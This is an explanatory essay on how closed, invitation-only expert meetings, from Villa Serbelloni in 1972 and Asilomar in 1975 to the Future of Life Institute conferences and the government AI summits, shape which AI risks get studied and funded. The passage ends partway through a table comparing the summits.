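# How Closed Expert Meetings Shape Which AI Risks Are Studied

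## What a closed expert meeting is and how it could steer research

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The field has far more possible topics than researchers or money, so funders, governments and scientists rely on lists that rank the risks or set out what to study first. Many of those lists come from closed convenings, which are meetings that people can attend only by invitation, whether or not the organisers publish the results. Readers can take such a list as the view of experts in general, even though it rests on the judgement of a few dozen invited people. How much the choice of invitees matters is a hard empirical question.

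Closed meetings vary widely in size. *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) reported that about 1,500 people were due at an invitation-only summit in Dublin in October 2026. A month earlier, King Charles III had invited about 30 AI figures to a Scottish country house. Before that meeting, a royal official said the king would keep his views to himself but could "convene top level stakeholders", according to *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026). At the meeting, however, the king told executives from Nvidia, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that the world needs means of control "before it is all too late", according to *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026). Convening still matters when a host expresses no views, because the host decides who will talk to whom.

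### The terms

Agenda setting means influencing which questions people take up, rather than how they answer them. An organiser who puts the theft of AI models on the programme and leaves out job losses has set the agenda, even if she never speaks. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), an introductory guide, describes a stronger form, the power to set an agenda that others "must follow". Few meetings on AI risk can compel anyone, so the weaker sense is more useful here.

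A scope rule is a decision, usually made before the meeting, about which topics participants may discuss. Two months before its 2023 AI safety summit, the UK government published five objectives. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Harm from an older, narrower system, such as a program that wrongly flags benefit claimants for fraud, does not fit that objective well.

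Panel composition is the mix of professions, employers, countries and prior views among the experts the organisers consult. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts through the Delphi method, a series of anonymous questionnaires. Of the 211 whose region it lists, 167 worked in North America or Europe and two in Africa. Nine came from frontier AI companies and 102 from universities.

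A selection effect is a result that reflects whom the organisers chose rather than what the participants learned from each other. Suppose 20 cybersecurity specialists meet for two days and rank model theft as the worst risk. If they would have given the same ranking by post before the meeting, the meeting did not change it.

The consensus threshold is the share of participants who must agree before a statement counts as the group's view. The organisers of a 2017 meeting that drew up principles for AI set it at 90%.

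Finally, under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. If an engineer admits that her company could not detect a certain kind of break-in, a published account may repeat the admission but may not name her or the company. As a side effect, readers often cannot learn who produced the published account.

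### Why organisers close the door, and what it costs

Organisers usually close a meeting so that people will speak candidly. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a research institute's guide for its own events, presents the rule as a way for groups to get more candid information. Competing companies particularly need this privacy, because when an employee describes a safety problem in public, rivals and journalists hear about it too. Some subjects are also dangerous to discuss openly. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop under the Chatham House Rule on how to protect AI systems from attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Discussing the weakest defences in public would help those attackers.

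Trust also depends on who else is present, so the guest list can limit which topics a meeting covers, even without a written rule. Before the 2023 UK summit, the research organisation GovAI held a small closed workshop on what the summit should try to achieve. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, reported that several attendees saw the summit as perhaps the only chance to bring China into global AI governance, and that one disagreed with inviting it. They listed as one drawback that participants might explore some important topics less freely with Chinese representatives in the room.

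A closed meeting can also be quick to set up. Gekker and colleagues needed 14 people to rate 68 projects. By contrast, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, a large scientific review (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This means the host doesn't choose the members, but the panel presumably takes much longer to set up.

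Critics most often complain that closed meetings are lopsided. Carolan found that companies and business groups held 37 of the 45 speaking slots on the Dublin agenda. A panel on AI in health included four companies but no patients or health authorities. After Irish trade unions complained in public, the organisers added one union speaker, who was to share a ten-minute slot with an employers' group. The unions could complain because they knew about a planned panel on the workplace, but the guest list was never made public, so outsiders could not raise the same objection to it.

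People who keep meeting each other may also come to think alike over time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, who described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk of "epistemic monoculture". Opening the meetings to more people may not solve this. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) compared how two communities, one decentralised and one corporate, debated technical standards for AI agents, and found that a small elite steered both. In the decentralised community, the elite consisted of whoever stayed in the discussion.

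### From the invitation to the research

There are several stages between drawing up a guest list and funding a research project, and a risk can be dropped at any of them without anyone arguing against it. The workshop on AI security is a good example because Gekker and colleagues, who work mainly at the think tank RAND and the security company Irregular, wrote down most of what they did.

Gekker and colleagues first invited 30 experts, whom they found through professional networks and outreach to organisations in the field, to preliminary interviews. Five took part. The later workshop had seven participants from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The researchers acknowledge that recruiting this way may have biased the sample. A risk can be missed at this stage if the organisers don't know the people who worry about it, or if those people are too busy to come.

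The organisers had already narrowed the field by defining AI security as the area where cybersecurity and AI meet, and treating AI's wider role in national security strategy as mostly out of scope. Every meeting needs some such limit, but a topic outside it gets no score, and a later reader can easily mistake the missing score for a judgement that the topic is unimportant. To address this, *Agentic Analysis* proposes a periodic audit of what a community is not discussing.

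Whoever writes the first draft has a large advantage. The security researchers compiled a list of 60 projects from the five interviews, which participants received before the workshop. The participants then brainstormed additions, and after the researchers merged duplicates, the list had 68 projects. This could mean that the first list was good, or that reading a long list beforehand fixed people's idea of what belonged on it. Irregular, whose staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, sells services that several of the final recommendations would make more valuable. The paper discloses this at length, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for any effect on the method or the recommendations.

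The same advantage exists on a larger scale. For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a planning committee of eight prepared a consultation draft, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented on it. All eight sat on the 14-member steering committee for the 2026 update. Commenting on a draft is better for catching errors than omissions, because someone has to notice that a topic is missing and then make the case for adding it. Some organisers acknowledge their influence on the text. *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (2026), the summary of a workshop held that July, states that its framing is largely the organiser's own.

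How participants share their views can also affect which risks are studied. If a risk has only one advocate and that person stays quiet, it drops out of the discussion. The Chatham House Rule helps only partly, because it protects speakers from outsiders but not from the rivals, employers and possible funders in the room. Participants at the security workshop scored each project independently before discussing their reasons, which makes unpopular opinions more likely to show up in the scores.

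### What counts as agreement

Some texts leave the rule vague. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims at "points of broad consensus", but its account of the process doesn't define that phrase with a number. A number makes the rule clear but not neutral, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that 95% of the experts in group X think a certain risk belongs on the list, and 60% of those in group Y. The threshold is 90%. A room of 90 X and 10 Y gives

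0.95 × 90 + 0.60 × 10 = 91.5,

so 91.5% agree and the risk is listed. A room of 80 X and 20 Y gives

0.95 × 80 + 0.60 × 20 = 88,

and the risk is not listed. No one changed their mind. The tipping point lies where the share of X in the room equals (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or about 86%. With 86 X and 14 Y the risk just passes, at 90.1%. Swap one X for one Y and it just fails, at 89.75%.

By the formula, the mix of invitees determines whether the risk is listed only when the threshold lies between the two groups' rates of support. With a threshold of 50%, the risk would be listed whatever the mix, and with 97% it never would be. High thresholds therefore give a small minority of invitees the most power to keep a risk off the list, even though they look cautious.

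Chance also affects the result of a small meeting, so two organisers with the same recruitment policy could publish different lists. If an organiser draws ten people at random from group X alone, the chance that at least nine support listing the risk is about 91%. With eight from X and two from Y, it falls to about 66%.

Rankings based on averages can also be sensitive to one person's score. Gekker and colleagues asked for importance scores from 1 to 5 and converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before taking the mean, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 participants scored a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised its mean by 90/14, or about 6.4 points. The projects ranked first and fifth were about 6 points apart, and the tenth and eleventh about 2, so one such change could have altered which projects made the top ten. Gekker and colleagues warn that the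 conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups are sensitive to individual judgements.

### How the text travels

The published record of a closed meeting depends on who writes it and who agrees to be quoted. Dunn's (2026) report on a conference about children and AI at Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, carries a notice that such reports reflect the rapporteur's personal interpretation. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) quotes only participants who gave explicit consent. That is fair to the speakers, but it is most likely to leave out the remarks that took some courage to make.

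To steer research, the text must then reach someone with money or authority, and sometimes such a person attended the meeting. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists at least four staff members of the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, among the participants. In other cases, a government connects the meeting to people with authority. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) held a closed-door meeting in New Delhi with two think tanks, and India's technology ministry designated it an official preparatory event for the country's 2026 AI summit. A risk that all participants agreed on can still go unstudied if no funder has a programme that fits it.

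New lists also draw on earlier ones. The Singapore planning committee assembled its 2025 draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and from agendas by companies, public bodies and academics. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) consulted researchers and funders in ten countries for a paper on AI safety funding and built on research priorities that scientists had already set out. This borrowing saves work and makes separate documents agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because a gap in the first list can pass into the next.

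### Influence or reflection

Showing that a closed meeting did steer research is much harder than describing how it could, because the participants bring their agenda with them. Before the king's meeting took place, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace, and the heads of two rival companies had publicly agreed. If research on slowing AI development grows from here, the meeting will be one of several possible causes, and not the strongest.

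Money and new technology also make a meeting's influence harder to judge. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which assembles 323 dated events in the field's history, puts grants for AI governance at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023, and attributes the surge to the release of ChatGPT. Its figures only partly support this, because grants had already reached $10.3 million in 2022 and ChatGPT came out at the very end of that year. The same dataset has about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, yet papers on it rose from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The grant figures exclude companies' spending on their own researchers, but a grant programme prompted by a meeting can hardly have driven that rise.

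A meeting can also seem to have influenced research when something else shaped both. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member of the large funder Coefficient Giving, mentions that the funder has supported research training programmes as well as the Curve conference and events run by the research organisation FAR.AI. If a topic is prominent at one of these events and then attracts more researchers, the funder's earlier interest may explain both.

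Omissions are even harder to trace. Political scientists call the quiet exclusion of an issue a "nondecision". Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept does not separate covert control from a general bias in the surroundings. The objection applies here because the finished document looks the same whether somebody kept a risk off the list or it never occurred to anyone in that circle.

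The explanations make different predictions. If a meeting merely recorded an existing agenda, its priorities should already appear in papers and grants from before the invitations went out, and later work on them should grow as fast among people with no connection to the meeting as among attendees. If the meeting had an effect of its own, the growth rate should change afterward, and change more among attendees than among similar people who did not attend. Topics added to the text late should also gain more than comparable topics that were narrowly left out. The best test would choose attendees at random.

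No single kind of evidence shows all of that. Historical records establish the order of events. Comparisons between summits show whether topics change when the host and guests change, although other things in the world also change between summits. Successive drafts show the stage at which a risk was added or removed. Field studies follow researchers after a meeting and compare them with others who didn't attend. Controlled experiments assign people to panels at random, but usually on questions far from AI. Surveys and structured rankings of AI risks measure how much groups of experts already disagree. In the invented example, the result depended entirely on the gap between 95% and 60%. Where the gap between real groups is smaller, the choice of guests has less effect.

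## Historical records of three invitation-only meetings

Organisers rarely explain in public why they invited some people and left out others, but their letters to funders, programmes and guest lists can show years later how a meeting took shape. Good records exist for a little-known conference on machine intelligence in 1972 and for the famous meeting on genetic engineering at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The third case is a pair of AI conferences that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, held in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017.

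### Villa Serbelloni, 1972

In June 1972, ten men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, discussing threats that might arise if machines matched human intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation funded and hosted the meeting. Historians had barely mentioned it before Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructed it from letters and conference papers in London and New York archives.

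Donald Michie, who ran machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh University, proposed the conference and chose the guests. Cordell Green came from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson from Syracuse. John McCarthy had organised the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow worked for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth man, Lord Balfour of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, was the only one without a background in the field. Michie valued him as a "lay assessor", but Balfour had a personal interest in the subject rather than expertise in another relevant discipline.

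Michie considered this a varied group because it mixed universities, companies and people with military experience. The villa's director, William Olson, disagreed, writing that besides "computerologists" the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie of Strathclyde University, was a psychologist and was also staying at the villa. Michie had insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference, and Olson gave in, but he still counted her among the wives as a "non-conferee". Green's outline of the discussions leaves her out, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

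The reading list was as narrow as the guest list. Michie included an essay by the computing professor Joseph Weizenbaum, who was pessimistic about the effects of computers, but also two technical papers that do not discuss society. He left out well-known work on scientists' responsibilities by Bertrand Russell and Norbert Wiener. The psychologist Richard Gregory did not attend, although Michie had relied on one of his papers to win the funding. Gregory held that the most important questions were ethical and that nobody could settle them by adding up outcomes.

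The title changed too. Michie first proposed a conference on "the social responsibility" of people working on machine intelligence, and in April 1971 he listed only threats: lost jobs, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers. By June 1972 the subject was "the social implications" of the research, which no longer mentioned researchers' responsibility and could include benefits. Green's outline contains about as many benefits as risks.

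Some of the risks the group discussed would fit into a current list. One was "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", which is close to the reason researchers now give for studying what happens inside AI models. The group also worried about people handing over decisions to machines, about tools for "political megalomaniacs" and for mass persuasion, and about cut-throat international competition. Yet in the reserved conclusion they all signed, they acknowledged increasingly important social consequences, said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and committed nobody to further work.

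Michie also gave everyone the same questionnaire on the first and last days, a good idea that few organisers since have copied. He asked how many years away human-level machines were, on a scale from five to fifty, whether human intellectual life would wither or improve, and whether there was a significant risk of a machine "take-over". Matching answers on the two days would have pointed to a selection effect. Powell describes the questions but not how the answers changed. Michie later sent the survey to 67 British and American computer scientists and published their forecasts.

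The group could name these risks but wanted to wait. Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous" and attributes the group's wish to wait to threats to funding and the researchers' own confident guesses about the future. The evidence for this is uneven. McCarthy's phrase "too early to speculate" comes from a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, and Powell corrects a statement on the same page that McCarthy refused to attend. Letters that Balfour and Olson wrote in June 1972 are better evidence that people at the villa had doubts about the timing, but they don't show that the doubts were insincere.

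Funding explains the new title better than it explains the delay. While Michie was preparing the conference, the mathematician James Lighthill was conducting a government-backed review of British AI research. Michie knew before he set the final agenda that the review would move money away from his own work. Defending his field would have given him an obvious reason to add benefits to the programme, but he was also the one who kept asking for more discussion of the risks, even though he had the most to lose. Lighthill had no direct say over Stanford, Xerox or IBM, although Powell notes that American government money for basic research was also shrinking.

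There is stronger evidence for optimism about AI as an explanation, at least for McCarthy. In the speech he drafted that April, he predicted that AI would help people "understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". That belief would have given him a sincere reason to wait. Another plausible explanation is that ten people had to sign one text, so the most reluctant could limit what it said. Powell does not settle how faith in the research and fear for funding combined in each person.

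The list led to no further work, although Michie tried to follow it up. He asked for £4,000 to run a two-year study, but Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for it. He tried to hold a second conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, inviting a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, but each time he failed to find enough money or participants.

### Asilomar, 1975

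Biologists had more success in turning a closed meeting into rules. By 1973 they could splice together DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared accidentally creating new diseases. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists to suspend certain experiments, and everyone complied. The Asilomar conference of February 1975 was meant to decide whether the experiments could resume, and under what precautions.

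About 150 people attended the Asilomar conference, including 16 journalists, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) lists 140 scientists and a handful of lawyers and journalists. The counts differ slightly, but by either one most attendees were scientists. They were chiefly molecular biologists, and many wanted to do the experiments under discussion. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an AI safety institute, Grace (2015) reports accusations that the organisers left out health and environmental specialists because they had less interest in the research continuing. She also found signs of the opposite bias, as the organisers apparently favoured people who were worried about the consequences.

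Working on the technique may have distorted people's judgement. Berg and two other leading scientists, James Watson and Maxine Singer, all remarked that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Although each researcher is biased about a different experiment, a meeting of practitioners can't easily correct for this, because they all gain if the field goes ahead.

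The conference strictly limited its scope to laboratory accidents, excluding military uses of the technique and the genetic engineering of humans. According to Blue and Hogan, Berg later argued that the meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. Another motive for the narrow scope was to keep politicians from taking over regulation. According to Grace, many of the scientists expected the government to step in if they didn't regulate themselves, and a visible quarrel would have made that more likely.

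The five organisers managed the agreement closely. They doubted that the conference would reach consensus, so they planned to avoid a vote and present the recommendations as their own statement. When the participants insisted on voting, an overwhelming majority backed the text. Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique, voted against it. The organisers then edited the statement further, and some participants disliked the result. The organisers also declined to publish one working group's dissent at length. Grace cites a later claim, based on the recollections of Cohen and his co-inventor Herbert Boyer, that people had been afraid to vote according to their real views. Both men were critics of the process, so their memories are not neutral evidence.

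There was also a financial interest in the technique, which most participants did not know about. One of the organisers, a Stanford researcher, had learned of a patent application on it. He said nothing because the news would have made the conference look like a way of lifting the moratorium for profit and would probably have caused it to fail, according to *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), South Seattle Emerald's summary of Cobb's account. Cohen, one of the inventors, voted against the statement, which does not fit the simplest version of that suspicion. Still, participants might have judged one another's arguments differently if they had known about the patent application.

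Overlapping committee memberships show how the meeting's conclusions turned into policy. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) records that seven of the 11 scientists who signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause went on to serve as conference organisers or on its working groups. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, appointed a committee of 15, including three working group members, to write detailed guidelines. One of the three, David Hogness, had also signed the 1974 letter, and he chaired the four-person subcommittee that wrote the first draft.

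Scientists from Berkeley, Harvard, MIT and Toronto led a petition calling that draft too weak, and a different subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter revised it. In 1976, the NIH committee added a professor of government and a bioethicist. The NIH director's own advisory committee that year included a judge, a student, a laboratory technician and a consumer advocate. These outsiders joined after a draft existed and the boundaries of the subject were set. The NIH adopted the guidelines in 1976 as a condition of its funding, so a laboratory could ignore them only by giving up its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily.

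Critics object mainly to the question the scientists chose to answer, and less to the guidelines themselves. In Blue and Hogan's summary, the bioethicist Ben Hurlbut argues that Asilomar "gets democracy wrong" because people should shape a technology according to a shared idea of the public good, instead of leaving this to those who stand to profit. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science policy, have called for new global institutions that would bring in a wider range of views. Berg's explanation of why the participants could agree doesn't really answer these critics, because they doubt that the agreement settled the right question.

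Some evidence supports Berg's explanation. Grace mentions a later attempt to copy Asilomar for stem-cell research, which apparently failed because the disputed issues weren't scientific. At an anniversary meeting in 2000, the legal scholar Alexander Capron brought together philosophers, historians, ethicists, lawyers and officials as well as scientists. They concluded that the old model no longer worked, partly because opinion on biotechnology was too polarised for consensus and partly because so many scientists now had commercial interests. The group was broader than at Asilomar and the subject had become more divisive in 25 years, so either change could have made agreement harder.

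Later events also show the drawback of the narrow scope. Grace concludes that the dangers the meeting addressed were probably close to non-existent. Human genetic modification, which it excluded, became a practical possibility. In 2015, Berg helped organise another meeting modelled on Asilomar, this time about editing human embryos and with ethicists taking part, but three years later the scientist He Jiankui edited embryos anyway. The other excluded subject looks less urgent in hindsight. David Baltimore, one of the 1975 organisers, judged in Grace's study that natural organisms remained more promising as weapons than engineered ones. The participants in 1975 also had to decide whether to resume particular experiments, and embryo editing had no bearing on that decision. Excluding it did harm only if people later mistook the exclusion for a judgement on the subject's importance.

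### Puerto Rico, 2015

The first conference held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had an unusually direct link to funding. The programme and group photograph in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) list 79 participants, who met from 2 to 5 January under the Chatham House Rule and without journalists. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the organisers did not make the event public until it was over. The participants included the founders of DeepMind, academics in computer science, economics and law, several people already working on AI safety, and Elon Musk.

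The main product was a document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in a magazine in 2015. It divides the near-term work into economics, law and ethics, and computer science. Under the last heading it asks for four kinds of research:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its specification
- validity, or making sure that the specification doesn't produce unwanted behaviour
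- security against manipulation
- control by humans once the system is running

The longer-term part uses the same four headings for machines that surpass people at most tasks. It includes work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction or shutdown.

It is unclear how much of this came from the meeting. The document acknowledges input from attendees, but two of the local organisers, János Kramár and Richard Mallah, contributed heavily to its first version. An open letter supporting the priorities circulated at the conference itself (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). The economics, legal and long-term topics also match sessions that the organisers had scheduled before the meeting.

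Much of the agenda was older still. Russell and colleagues describe their document as a continuation of a 2008–09 panel of the main American AI association, whose chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, both sat on FLI's organising committee. That panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, but wanted more research on it and on understanding complex systems. The Puerto Rico meeting included a three-hour session on the subject. Russell and colleagues repeat the panel's scepticism and recommend the same research. Their document mostly collected ideas that several small groups were already working on.

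The funding changed after the conference. On 15 January, ten days after it ended, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) announced Musk's gift. FLI then invited research proposals and issued the priorities document with the invitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk decided to give after seeing how many leading researchers had signed the open letter. This is the recipient's account, but it quotes Musk making the same point. He was already advising the Cambridge centre on such risks, so he may have needed little persuading.

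The sums are easy to mix up. Musk gave $10 million, of which FLI set aside $6 million for the first round. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, added $1,186,000, as it explained in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). For the first round that makes

6,000,000 + 1,186,000 = 7,186,000 dollars,

which agrees with FLI's announcement of about $7 million for 37 projects. The $11 million in the headline is the two gifts in full, including $4 million that FLI held back for later. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a lower total of $6.5 million for 37 researchers. The earlier figure was for planned awards, so some grants may have shrunk before FLI paid them, but it doesn't explain the difference.

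The projects were as broad in scope as the document. They covered ways for AI to learn human preferences, AI systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. The largest known award, $1.5 million or about a fifth of the total, went to a policy centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spoken in Puerto Rico. The technical abstract for one project, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins by citing FLI's priorities document, which itself cites several of the institute's papers. The institute's researchers had found their topic before the meeting and could now cite an expert consensus when applying for funding.

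People who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting were over-represented among the competition's winners. Of the 25 people who gave talks as grant winners at FLI's 2017 workshop, 11 appear in the Puerto Rico photograph. Even if none of the other winners had been there, attendees would have had at least 11 of the 37 awards, or 30%. If all 79 attendees had applied, which is most unlikely, they would have been only about 26% of the nearly 300 applicants. The most likely reason for the difference is that FLI had invited prominent researchers, who tend to write strong proposals, but familiarity may have helped too. Daniel Dewey, one of the document's three authors, also helped to administer the competition. Howie Lempel, who reviewed first-round applications for Open Philanthropy, had been in Puerto Rico.

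Some influences on the topics had nothing to do with the Puerto Rico conference. Finalists learned by email that cheaper proposals had better chances, and FLI capped the overhead universities could charge. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure on budgets may have led some strong applicants to withdraw, and may partly explain why there was little work on deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI.

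Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that other funders would have supported some of the projects anyway, but doubted that this was true of most. It described the competition as the first formal call for proposals in the field, and the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academics to work on AI safety. The case for an effect on the amount of research is therefore stronger than the case for an effect on its subjects.

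### Asilomar, 2017

Two years later, FLI held a larger conference at the site of the 1975 meeting. It began with a workshop where the grant winners presented their work, so the first meeting's results were part of the second meeting's programme. All seven members of the conference's scientific organising committee had been on the 2015 committee, and 47 of the 79 people named in Puerto Rico came again.

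Published attendance figures differ widely. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, but Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), FLI's own record, lists 156 people by name and one unidentified person. The list omits Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who spoke. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, gives 150. The true number was therefore about 160. The larger figure may come from confusing attendees with signatories, since more than 1,500 people had signed the conference's principles by the end of that month, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The difference matters because agreement among 160 selected guests is much weaker evidence of what a field thinks than agreement among 1,000.

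The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the 23 Asilomar AI Principles were developed. The organisers first read existing reports and compiled a long list of views on how society should manage AI. They condensed this list into draft principles by looking for overlaps, which favours ideas that many reports already share. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and heavily revised the draft.

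At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They added several principles, improved others and sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% supported. If everyone on Conn's list voted, 16 objectors were enough to reject a principle. FLI's account omits the number of votes and the rejected principles. The rejected principles would be the best evidence of what this group could not agree on.

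This process was more open than the one in 1975, when the organisers had hoped to avoid a vote. The attendees could change the text before they arrived and again in small groups, and they voted on alternatives. But requiring 90% agreement favours wording that few people can object to. One principle reads, in part, that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, agreed with this as a matter of scientific caution, but said it "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorism. His signature counts as support for the principle, but it doesn't show how he would have divided a research budget.

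Blue and Hogan argue that the principles promote longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the distant future. They also argue that the process behind the principles shut out the public and strengthened the industry's control over how AI is governed. In their view, talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from present harms such as surveillance, discrimination and the concentration of corporate power.

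The charge about the public is largely right. FLI chose the guests and the topics, and other people could read or sign the principles but had no part in writing them. The organisers published most of the talks, which helped outsiders judge the discussion but gave them no influence over it. However, Blue and Hogan were wrong to name Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology companies, among the thinkers who were "conspicuously absent", because Conn's list of guests includes her. Critics were a small minority, but Kate Crawford, another critic, spoke on the panel about law, and the policy panel included speakers from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch.

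The charge of longtermism is partly right. Two of the four themed sessions were about human-level AI and superintelligence, and Bostrom and others who worry about the far future were prominent speakers. The other two sessions covered economics and law, and the principles include personal privacy, shared prosperity and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. The principles are not ranked, so a reader can't infer priorities from the list.

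Blue and Hogan contrast the wealthy backers of 2017 with the publicly funded scientists of 1975, and they quote Berg's own warning that such meetings come too late once corporate scientists dominate a field. By that standard, the AI meeting may well have come too late, since its speakers included people from Google, Facebook, IBM, Apple and OpenAI, and Musk was a sponsor. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the patent gave the 1975 meeting a commercial side too, and the commercial interests in 2017 were at least visible on the programme.

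The Future of Life Institute defends its meeting on the grounds that the people who build a technology need to talk to each other. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* argues that meetings of experts "can significantly improve common understanding", and the organisers said they wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision at all. Inviting AI experts is a sensible way to start answering that question, but it can't settle it, because the organisers chose whom to invite and a 90% vote measures agreement only among those people.

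Blue and Hogan believe that the principles set the agenda for later statements on AI ethics. Their clearest example is FLI's open letter of March 2023, which cited the principles in support of its call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Because FLI had also organised the conference, the letter shows that the principles were useful to FLI but is weaker evidence that they changed anyone else's mind.

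### From sequence to cause

Records are most useful when a historian can use them to follow particular people or sentences from one stage to the next. Hogness took part in the call for a pause, then in a working group at Asilomar, and then in the subcommittee that drafted the NIH guidelines. FLI's document accompanied a call for proposals, and an applicant cited it. In both cases, it would be hard to argue that the meeting was unrelated to what followed.

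It is much harder to say what would have happened without the meeting. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, his report on the conference's fiftieth-anniversary event, tells people who use insulin to be grateful for genetic engineering and Asilomar, because engineered microbes now make the drug. Genetic engineering certainly made this possible, but Asilomar helped only if the research would otherwise have stayed on hold or faced stricter laws. The scientists who called for the pause had always meant it to be temporary, and the NIH might well have written safety rules anyway, though perhaps different ones.

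Judging closed meetings by the well-known ones also overstates their influence. People study Asilomar because it led to rules, whereas Serbelloni remained obscure for half a century because so little came of it. There must have been other closed meetings on AI that produced a list, changed nothing and left no papers.

Comparing the failures with the successes would help, but the cases here differ in too many ways. In both 1972 and 2015, a small group of specialists worried about losing control of machines they did not understand. Michie could not raise £4,000 for a follow-up, while FLI received $10 million within days. One explanation is that FLI had a rich donor. Another is that AI had advanced for 43 years, which made the worry sound less far-fetched to everyone, including the donor.

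Secrecy also limits what later historians will find. Powell could follow the change of title at Serbelloni because Michie and the foundation exchanged letters for almost two years and the letters were kept. For the Puerto Rico meeting, the public has slides, a programme and a photograph, but no record of who argued for what. The most useful missing papers are probably the proposals that FLI turned down. A researcher could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whether the rejected applicants studied the same problems with other funding. Open Philanthropy saw those proposals in 2015 and wrote that it could not share them.

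## What changed when the host and guest list of the AI summits changed

The government AI summits can be compared more closely than Serbelloni and Asilomar because they belong to one series and took place within two and a half years. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Each host chose the topics and most of the guests.

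| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Understand and manage the risks of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | AI in the public interest | "People, planet, progress" |
| Guests | 28 countries and the EU; about 150 people | Nearly the same governments | More than 1,000 people from about 100 countries | More than 100 countries, plus a large public exhibition |
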